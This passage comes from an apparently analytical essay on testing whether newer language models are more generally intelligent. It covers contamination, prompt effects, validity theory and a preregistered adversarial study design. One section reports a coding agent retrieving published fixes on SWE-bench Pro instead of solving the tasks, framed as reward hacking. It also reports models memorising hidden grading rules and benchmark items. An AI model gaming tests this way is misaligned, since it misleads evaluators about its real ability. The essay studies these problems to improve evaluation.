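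But GPT-4 still did better than GPT-3.5 on the changed versions of ten of the 11 tasks, so familiarity with the usual versions can't explain its whole lead. The chess result adds little evidence, since guessing would score 50%. On the compass task, the one exception, GPT-3.5 averaged 34% across six changes to the compass and GPT-4 averaged 26%, although GPT-4 was well ahead on the normal version. GPT-4 therefore came close to dominating GPT-3.5 across these tasks, but didn't.

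Wu and colleagues accept that some changes to a task may make it harder as well as less familiar. They suspect that people would also do worse at arithmetic in base 9 if they had to hurry, but could manage it with enough time. A drop in one model's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. Comparing two models on the same changed task is safer, because both face the extra difficulty.

### Contamination in newer models

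A later training cutoff can look like greater ability on forecasting questions. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), GPT-5.4 predicted 69.2% of events correctly using only what it had learned in training. Its accuracy fell to 52.7% when *WorldReasoner* excluded 65 of the 120 questions because they were open before the model's cutoff. For a Gemini model with an earlier cutoff, only 12 questions were excluded, and accuracy changed by less than two points. Newer models usually have later cutoffs, so old forecasting questions favour them.

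*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared model rankings on all 208 of its forecasting questions with rankings on the 94 that no model could have learned about in training. The correlation was only 0.53. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth, while the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because 94 questions are too few to reliably rank models of similar ability.

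Other kinds of question show no such pattern. *ORQA* (2026) tested 15 models on professional knowledge, and 14 did at least as well on questions based on sources published after their cutoffs as on older ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did 2.1 points worse. GPT-5.4's result is based on only three of the newer questions. *LongSocialBench* (2026) also found that models were not generally better at online discussions from 2008 to 2018 than at discussions from early 2026. One likely reason is that a model can remember the answer to a forecasting question if its training data includes the outcome, whereas understanding a new discussion mostly takes skills it can learn from older text.

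Changing the facts a question depends on can show that a model relies on memory, even without a date to compare. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) altered the values in data tables but kept the questions the same. GPT-5.4 Mini's score didn't drop on questions that only required reading one cell, but it fell about 10 points on harder questions and 19 on the hardest. Stronger models lost less but still made more mistakes with the altered tables than with the originals.

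The most direct evidence comes from base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four of these models some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. Across all runs, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and copied a spelling mistake.

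The study then marked every reproduced question as wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmark scores:

| Base model | Original average | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first to last of the four models when all reproduced questions are marked wrong. That is too harsh, because ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. The drop shows that its lead is unreliable, but not that it is the weakest model. It would be fairer to compare the models only on questions that none of them reproduced.

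Successive versions of a model can differ in this way too. The same study tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and the earlier Kimi K3 on tasks whose grading rules are partly hidden. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't give the vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for K3. Someone comparing only the two versions' scores could mistake better memory of the test for greater intelligence.

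### Prompts and computing time

Changing only the prompt can change which model scores higher. On the normal version of Wu and colleagues' compass task, GPT-3.5 scored 87% and GPT-4 scored 79%. After they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, GPT-4 scored 98% and GPT-3.5 scored 82%. The same phrase reduced GPT-4's accuracy at base-8 addition from 82% to 60%, but adding one worked example then raised it to 97%. Giving GPT-4 16 worked examples raised its accuracy at base-9 addition from 39% to 88%. So part of GPT-4's poor performance on the changed tasks came from the prompts.

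A change of format may affect every model about equally. When *LongSocialBench* replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones, accuracy fell by 7.6 points but the models stayed in the same order. Multiple choice had exaggerated how well all the models understood the discussions.

Issues with computing time can look like contamination. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a reasoning model on the AIME, a school mathematics competition. The model solved 58.5% of problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's training data ended.

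However, the model often failed to finish its reasoning. It finished 11 of the 30 new problems and got all 11 right. It finished 62% of the old problems and got 90% of those right. When it didn't finish an old problem, it gave the right answer 6.6% of the time, probably from partial memory. Those answers contributed only about 2.5 percentage points of its 58.5% score on the old problems, so most of the gap came from finishing fewer of the new problems. Memory may still have played a larger part, since partly remembering a solution could help a model finish.

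### Attempts to repair coding tests

Coding benchmarks have gone through several rounds of repair. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimated that contamination accounted for up to 11.8% of the success rates of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified. On Multi-SWE-bench, which generally has harder bugs, the figure was up to 55.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro.

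SWE-bench Pro also uses bugs that programmers have already fixed, so a model with the right tools can look up the solution. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, written for the coding company Cursor, examined the records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the project's history and restricted internet access. Finding an existing fix is useful at work, but the test was meant to measure a different skill.

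Another benchmark, DeepSWE, addresses both problems. Epoch AI describes it as 113 programming tasks written from scratch, which agents attempt without internet access. According to VentureBeat, leading models that had scored within 30 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro were spread over 70 points on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% to zero. Contamination could explain these results, but so could the greater difficulty of the new tasks, because a weak model can solve some easy problems and no hard ones.

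Models may now be too familiar even with DeepSWE. MaxxBench, another benchmark, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5, but it stayed ahead, as GPT-4 mostly had against GPT-3.5 in 2023. The original scores still overstated how well both models would handle a modified task.

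### Patterns in systems that lack intelligence

Some researchers look for intelligence inside a model instead of in its answers. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to the language model Llama-2 and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They found that a linear formula could estimate each place's latitude and longitude from those numbers. In the first version of their paper, they claimed that language models had learned literal maps of the world, and many readers took this as a sign of understanding.

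Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (*Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, 2024) looked for similar patterns in much simpler systems. They built a small neural network and didn't train it. Its inputs included noisy coordinates of places, other facts about them and many random numbers. The same kind of formula could estimate the coordinates from the network's activations and produce a rough world map.

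In another example, they applied principal component analysis, which many researchers use to look for a general factor, to interest rates on US government bonds. The first two components followed the overall level of rates and the gap between long-term and short-term rates, both of which economists watch closely. The method is a formula for summarising data, and it produced these components without understanding economics.

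The untrained network is not an ideal comparison, because Altmeyer and colleagues gave it noisy coordinates, whereas Llama-2 received only place names. Llama-2 must have learned the connection between names and locations in training, and an untrained copy of Llama-2 given the same names would have tested that directly. But their main argument doesn't depend on this detail. If an untrained network, which everyone agrees is not intelligent, also shows a supposed sign of intelligence, that sign can't be used to tell intelligent systems from unintelligent ones.

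A test could be checked by comparing a model's score with that of a system that clearly lacks general intelligence, such as a program that guesses at random or looks up stored answers. No single task will pass this check, since a calculator adds better than most people and a chess computer plays better chess. But such systems would do poorly on a test that covers many unrelated tasks, including ones whose answers nobody could have stored.

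### Giving human tests to machines

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a language model an intelligence test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists check their tests on particular groups of people, and a score's meaning depends on those checks. The same score may have a different cause in other systems.

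Personality tests are a simple example. People rate statements from 1 to 5, and agreeing with a reversed statement lowers the score. Suppose a program answers 4 to every statement on a test where half are reversed. The ordinary statements score 4 and the reversed ones score 2, for an average of 3. Average human scores in one large sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 depending on the trait, so the program seems to have a normal human personality.

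Psychologists can describe the problem with a simple equation:

X = α + λξ + ε

In the equation X = α + λξ + ε, X is the test score, ξ is the hidden trait, λ is how much the average score rises with each unit of the trait, α is the average score when the trait is zero, and ε is random error. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Suppose λ is 10 for two groups, but α is 50 for one and 60 for the other because its members have practised similar questions. Ignoring random error, a score of 70 then corresponds to a trait level of 2 in the first group and 1 in the second.

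Narayanan and Kapoor made a related objection to GPT-4's exam results, arguing that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and too little on practical skills.

Sühr and colleagues acknowledge the important reply that researchers can rank models without assuming that the scores mean the same thing for models as for people. They cite work in which other researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks. The models' scores changed considerably, but their order stayed the same. The comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 also ranks models against each other, so it avoids the hardest part of the objection.

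But measurement invariance can also fail between two models. Sühr and colleagues say that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Their example is MMLU, the 57-subject exam, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If training on law raises a model's law score by 10 percentage points, the model gains about 176 correct answers. Its total score would rise even if its chemistry score fell by 50 points, a loss of about 152 correct answers, but hardly anyone would call that an increase in general intelligence.

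OpenAI made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the two models probably have more in common with each other than either has with a person. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of its lead, if any, comes from training on different subjects. The best available check is to use altered tasks like those of Wu and colleagues.

### Three kinds of evidence for validity

Ruling out other explanations is only part of showing that a test measures what it should. Psychologists also look for three kinds of positive evidence:

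- Convergent validity means that different tests of the same property agree. Two reasoning tests should rank models in a similar order.
- Discriminant validity means that a test doesn't agree too closely with tests of other properties. A reasoning test that ranks models exactly as a trivia quiz does may be measuring knowledge.
- Predictive validity means that scores forecast how a test-taker will do later or in another setting.

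Scores on most language model benchmarks rise together, which provides plenty of convergent evidence but makes discriminant evidence hard to get. Sühr and colleagues imagine a new benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers cite its correlation with other intelligence benchmarks as evidence that it measures general intelligence. If those older benchmarks instead measure model size and the amount of training data, the correlation suggests that IntelliBench does too.

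Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark designers provide evidence of validity. They searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. A team of 29 experts then reviewed these:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
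| Gave evidence of validity | 53.4% |
| Used random sampling to choose at least some questions | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions were of contested ideas, so general intelligence is one of many disputed constructs that people try to measure. Two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately well, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, few designers did the statistical work needed to tell whether a small lead was real or due to chance.

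Kearns, one of the reviewers, later tried to quantify validity by combining factor analysis with scaling laws. The main factor in factor analysis can end up standing for model size, while scaling laws predict performance from size but ignore errors in the benchmarks. Kearns's statistical model assumes that size influences a language model's abilities, that those abilities influence its scores, and that the scores also contain errors. It therefore doesn't simply subtract the effect of size. It fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis after allowing for its complexity, and it predicted benchmarks left out of the calculation better than scaling laws did.

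Kearns also hopes that using many benchmarks will average out the faults of individual ones. That works for unrelated faults, such as occasional errors in an answer key, but not for contamination, which tends to raise scores and can affect many benchmarks at once. ERNIE's average was inflated even though it combined 20 benchmark scores.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that researchers should work out how a construct relates to other things before they build a test for it. A nomological network is the set of these expected relationships. The network for reasoning would include narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and links to other abilities, such as working memory. Researchers would test the narrow tasks first, combine them into a measure of reasoning, then check whether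 that measure relates to the other abilities as expected.

With this approach, researchers can give a construct a meaning without first settling whether the construct is a real property inside the model. The approach is more practical for language models than for people, because researchers can run the same model on hundreds of tests. Freiesleben would start with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues also used, but accepts that the relationships it describes may differ in language models.

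A failed prediction is hard to interpret. If reasoning scores don't rise with working memory, the reasoning test may be bad, or the human theory may not apply to models. The network also needs some links to results that benchmark designers don't control, because a network made up entirely of benchmarks would repeat the circularity that Akbay criticises in intelligence testing.

### Predicting success on new tasks

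A model's average score doesn't help much to predict whether it will answer a particular question correctly. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on one AIME test, but that number is the same whether the next problem is easy or very hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to make better predictions by describing what each question requires.

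The researchers wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked some of its ratings against people's. They then tested 15 language models on the questions and estimated the level each could handle on every scale.

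In a simplified example with four scales, a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the model is only at level 2. To make actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a program on the demand ratings and each model's past results. This program predicted success on individual questions better than programs that used only the question's text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

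Unlike scores from factor analysis, the ability levels don't depend on which other models are in the study. Separate scales for knowledge and reasoning also help test the sceptic's suggestion that GPT-4 merely knew more than GPT-3.5. Among the models tested, knowledge depended mostly on size, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and social understanding. If a new model improved only on the knowledge scales, the sceptic would have a good case. But these predictions are about benchmark questions, so they provide limited evidence about success elsewhere.

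Dhar and colleagues looked for that kind of evidence by comparing ARC-AGI scores with users' preferences. They also compared models on three more practical tests, including one on extracting information from text, and again found that models with high ARC-AGI scores did not always do well. Specialised training could explain some of these mismatches.

The Remote Labor Index is less like an exam than any of these tests. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6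 Astra.

A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is strong evidence that models have become much better at a range of paid work, but it doesn't mean that their general intelligence grew sixteenfold. A project counts only if the whole result is good enough, so small improvements can raise the score a lot, as they can on METR's longer tasks. Part of Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the other models could also come from its high effort setting, which gives a model more computation for each task.

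## A study that could support or refute the claim

Ruling out contamination or unequal computing time can show that a higher score is genuine, but a team must still decide, before it sees any results, what pattern of scores would count as more general intelligence. In the design described here, two groups write the tasks, one of them sceptical, and everyone agrees in advance on a rule that could decide the result against either side. The numbers are illustrative, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

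### Before anyone tests a model

The team first registers one reading of the claim in a dated plan that nobody can change later. The reading might be: "On written tasks that an educated adult could attempt within two hours, the newer model does better than the older one on average and in most task families." Here, "general" means breadth, as it did for the Microsoft team.

The plan should contain everything needed to run the study. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) put its predictions, pass marks, prompts and scoring scripts in one file before data collection began. It also recorded the exact version of each model, and its software stopped if the provider returned a different one.

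Small departures from a study's plan can change its conclusion. The registered plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what models leave out of medical answers, was to exclude empty answers, but the researchers scored GPT-5.2's empty answers as omissions. Under the original plan, GPT-5.2's result would not have been statistically significant. Readers can see this because the paper lists each registered test next to the one that was run.

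Registration protects less when the models already exist, because researchers can quietly try many prompts before registering. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tried 11 setups on two tasks that had no real effect. About 73% of the time, a setup that produced a false effect with one model failed to do so with the next model released. They therefore recommend registering a study before the model it will test exists.

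Two groups, one that expects the newer model to win and one that doubts it, then separately write ten task families each, with 100 questions per family. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) used a similar arrangement in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. A neutral team and supporters of the two rival theories agreed in advance on what would count as passing, and the supporters took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

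One group's tasks would not be enough, because reasonable designs can give different answers. For *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), 45 teams designed experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. The average effect was slightly negative (−0.09 standard deviations), but the true effects varied between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.18. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about three in ten designs would show a positive effect even with unlimited participants. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* reports significant differences between designs in all 11 analyses it collected, including this one.

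Both groups write their questions after both models' training cutoffs. They also avoid facts that became public between the two cutoffs, because only the newer model could have learned them.

Both models get the same prompts, tools and computing budget. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% of tasks at high effort and 54.4% at low effort. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, in the same study. Each model should also run in at least two harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how similarly different harnesses would rank the same models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across nine benchmarks.

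As a control, the team gives the same tests to a narrow specialist system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 80.9 on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, while a system built for that kind of test scored 88.4. If the team's rule ranked such a specialist above either language model, the test families would be too similar to measure breadth, and the team would have to discard the result.

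Finally, outsiders mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI used a similar method to compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts. Judges saw the answers unlabelled and in random order, and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of the prompts. A judge who often uses a model may still recognise its style, so questions with checkable answers are safer where a family can include them.

### An invented result

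Suppose the newer model's leads in the 20 families, in percentage points, are as follows. These numbers are invented:

−14, −6, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 18, 22, 27, 32, 36, 48

The average lead is 12 points, and the standard deviation between families is 15. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary if the team drew other families, is 15/√20, or about 3.4. For 20 families, a 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors in each direction, from about 5 to 19 points.

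Each question counts as +1 if only the newer model gets it right, −1 if only the older one does, and 0 otherwise. If the first two outcomes occur on 24% and 12% of questions, the newer model leads by 12 percentage points, and the standard deviation across questions is 59 points. If the study's 2,000 questions were independent, the standard error would be 59/√2,000, or 1.3 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 9 to 15 points.

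That interval is too narrow because a model that has improved at legal reasoning will tend to gain on many of the 100 legal questions at once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that allows for such clusters:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² )

Here d_ic is the difference on question i in family c, d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of questions. The formula sums the deviations from d̄ within each family before squaring, so a family whose questions all deviate in the same direction contributes a lot. It gives 3.3 for the invented result, almost the same as the calculation from family averages. DROP, a real benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found a standard error of 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when allowing for the shared passages.

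The right interval depends on what the team wants to know. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The same distinction applies to task families. The narrow interval roughly describes the lead on these 20 kinds of task. A claim about general intelligence needs the wide interval, which describes the lead on the wider population of tasks they came from.

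Adding questions to the same families would hardly help. Unlimited questions in each family would narrow the interval only to about 5.5 to 18.5, whereas doubling the number of families would narrow it to about 7 to 17. Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated how reliably agent benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 is perfect reliability. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, while adding unlimited similar tasks to a single benchmark raised it by at most 0.10.

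A sign test counts which model leads in each family and ignores the size of the lead. The newer model leads in 18 of the 20 families. If both models were equally likely to lead in each family, the chance of the newer model leading in 18 or more would be (190 + 20 + 1)/2²⁰, or about 0.0002. This calculation assumes that the families are independent, which may not be true if they use similar material. In one part of *InfoOrgBench* (2026), for example, every task draws on the same three sources. If five of the 20 families shared material like this, together they might provide little more evidence than one family.

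The newer model has a broad lead here but doesn't dominate the older one, because it trails in two families and the 14-point loss is probably too large to be due to chance.

### The decision rule

The claim is supported if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The newer model leads in at least 15 of the 20 families, and the 95% interval for its average lead is entirely above zero.
2. It stays ahead on average under any weights that give each family between 2.5% and 10% of the total, which is half to double an equal share.
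3. In each group's battery, it leads on average and in at least seven of the ten families.
4. The team correctly predicts the results on a third set of 20 families, which another group writes and keeps secret until the team has registered its prediction.

The invented result meets the first condition, since coin tosses would produce 15 or more heads only about 2% of the time. It also meets the second, because the newer model still leads by 5.2 points under the least favourable weights permitted, which give 10% to each of its six weakest families. Even if the sceptics wrote both of the families it lost, the newer model would lead in eight of their ten, so it would meet the third condition if it also led on average.

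For the fourth condition, the team could predict an average lead of between about 2 and 22 points on the 20 new families. With only 10, the range would be about 0 to 24, and almost any lead would count as a success. Even the narrower range is easy to hit, so the sceptics should register a rival prediction, perhaps that the newer model will lead only on questions that require more knowledge. The condition fails if the sceptics' prediction fits the results at least as well as the team's.

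Hardy and colleagues similarly used new benchmarks to compare two methods of ranking models. Rankings that accounted for differences between benchmarks and harnesses had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with four benchmarks left out of the analysis, compared with 0.46 for simple averages. However, three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

The team takes the first verdict in this table that fits:

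| Verdict | Result |
|---|---|
| Refuted | The whole 95% interval is below 2 points, the smallest average lead the team agreed would matter |
| Supported | All four conditions hold |
| Narrowed to "better at these tasks" | The interval is above zero, but some other requirement fails |
| Undecided | Anything else |

The claim would be narrowed if, for example, the newer model's average lead came from a few families, or disappeared in the sceptics' battery or the third set.

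Refuting the claim is difficult with 20 families. If the leads vary as much as in the example, the interval extends 7 points in each direction, so the older model would have to be ahead by more than 5 points on average to rule out a 2-point lead for the newer one. If the two models were really equal, the team would need more than 200 families to rule out that lead. Many comparisons between similar models will therefore be inconclusive.

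### What the public data show about GPT-4

Nobody ran such a study in 2023, so we can apply the rule only to results gathered for other purposes. The largest collection comes from OpenAI, which tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 34 exams and parts of exams. GPT-4 did better on 26, tied on seven and did worse on one, a school mathematics competition called the AMC 10. It tied on the AMC 10 when tested without images.

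The 34 exams are not 34 separate families. Fifteen are Advanced Placement exams for American high-school students, and three are exams for sommeliers. Sorted by subject, the exams form about eight families: law, language, mathematics, natural science, social science and humanities, medicine, coding, and wine. GPT-4 leads in all eight, which would have a probability of about 0.004 if it had an independent, even chance of leading in each. But anyone who sorts the exams now can see the scores, which could influence the grouping.

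GPT-4 also led on all seven academic benchmarks in the report, by about 6 to 35 points. Its largest lead was on GSM8K, and OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's practice questions in GPT-4's training data.

Evidence from outside OpenAI mostly points the same way. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), GPT-4 scored 24 out of 40, 3.5 points more than GPT-3.5, although the graders knew they were marking GPT-4. Wu and colleagues' altered tasks are the closest to a set of tests a sceptic would choose, and GPT-4 led on 10 of the 11.

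These results broadly fit the first three conditions, but nobody registered a prediction about a third set. Before GPT-4's training finished, OpenAI registered predictions of its success on HumanEval, the programming benchmark, and most were accurate. But those predictions were extrapolated from smaller models and covered only one skill. Under the rule, the public data therefore support only "better at these tasks", for a wide range of tasks. The data still make the broader claim likely, and they don't come close to refuting it.

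None of these scores is for the early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested, and other versions are imperfect substitutes. *LiveBench* (2024), for example, gave 44.8 to a January 2024 version and 49.6 to an April 2024 version. The later version scored higher in five of six categories but lower in data analysis.

OpenAI shut down the March 2023 version on March 26, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. It says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated access after a shutdown, so retesting a public version may be possible with its help. Only Microsoft and OpenAI could retest the early version, if they have kept it.

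### Running the study on two current models

GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, would be a suitable pair. Neither was on OpenAI's November 2026 list of models due for shutdown, and the company gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models. The team should still save all the answers so that others can mark them again later.

Successive models may be closer together than those in the invented example. *Benchmark Factory* is close to a trial run, because it predicted that GPT-5.5 would beat GPT-5.4 before testing both on 552 tasks. GPT-5.5 led by 5.3 points, with an interval of 1.6 to 8.9, and was ahead in four of five groups of tasks. But the interval treats the five groups as fixed, and if each group were a coin toss, GPT-5.5 would lead in at least four of them 19% of the time. The result supports the claim that GPT-5.5 is better at these tasks,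 but not a claim about other kinds of task.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. With families in place of questions, an 80% chance of detecting a lead requires approximately

number of families = 7.85 × (standard deviation between families)² / (lead)²

If the standard deviation is 15 points, detecting a 10-point lead takes about 18 families, and detecting a 5-point lead takes about 71. A team comparing the two Astra models should plan for about 71 families and raise the rule's thresholds to match.

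The writers can test their questions on a third model and drop those that are far too easy or too hard, which avoids tailoring the questions to either model in the study. The team should register how it will treat refusals. It should run the third set last, because its questions are no longer secret once they reach a company's servers.

Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 would follow the same steps, but each company's harness may work better with its own model. The team could test both models in each company's harness and in a neutral one, and accept a result only if it is the same in all three.

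Researchers could also register the study now and wait for the next model. A template from Thomas and colleagues requires them to state which future releases will qualify and how many unusable answers would disqualify a model.

### Is the rule just a definition?

A critic could object that the team claims to need no definition of general intelligence but supplies one by counting a lead in 15 of 20 families as more general intelligence. This is partly right, since the registered wording does define what the study tests. Someone who thinks general intelligence means learning quickly could accept the verdict and still deny that it is about general intelligence.

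But a definition can make a result true by stipulation. If "general intelligence" meant whatever these 20 families measure, as Boring proposed for intelligence tests, a third set of tasks that ranked the models the other way could not count against the claim. Such a ranking would count against it under the team's rule, which treats the 20 families only as fallible evidence about a wider range of tasks.

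The rule is also provisional, so the team should register what would make it change the rule. It should change the rule if it ranks the specialist above a language model, or if it gets a clear case wrong by ranking Llama 2, a 2023 model, above GPT-6.2 Astra. If knowledge tasks and unfamiliar problems ranked the models in opposite orders in both batteries and the third set, the team should report two rankings. It would have to test any revised rule on new tasks, because the old results would have influenced the revision.

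Other researchers have tested disputed ideas without first agreeing on a definition. Huber and colleagues let each team decide how to measure moral behaviour. Of the 45 designs, 23 measured cheating or deception, nine measured donations to charity, nine measured generosity to other participants and four measured something else. Huber and colleagues could still estimate an average effect and learned how much the result depended on the design.

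In the consciousness study, the results counted against both theories under the agreed criteria. One theory predicted lasting synchronisation between areas at the back of the brain, and the other predicted a burst of activity at the front when an image disappeared. Ferrante and colleagues found no sustained synchronisation of the predicted kind and generally no such burst.

People who agree on criteria can still reject the result. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the researchers declined to give a final verdict on the theories, and that supporters of one published their own interpretation of the data. Ferrante and colleagues had noted that supporters could change where in the brain their theory locates consciousness and keep the rest. Sceptics about language models could likewise say, after losing, that the tasks never tested general intelligence, but the registered plan would show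 that they had written half the tasks themselves.
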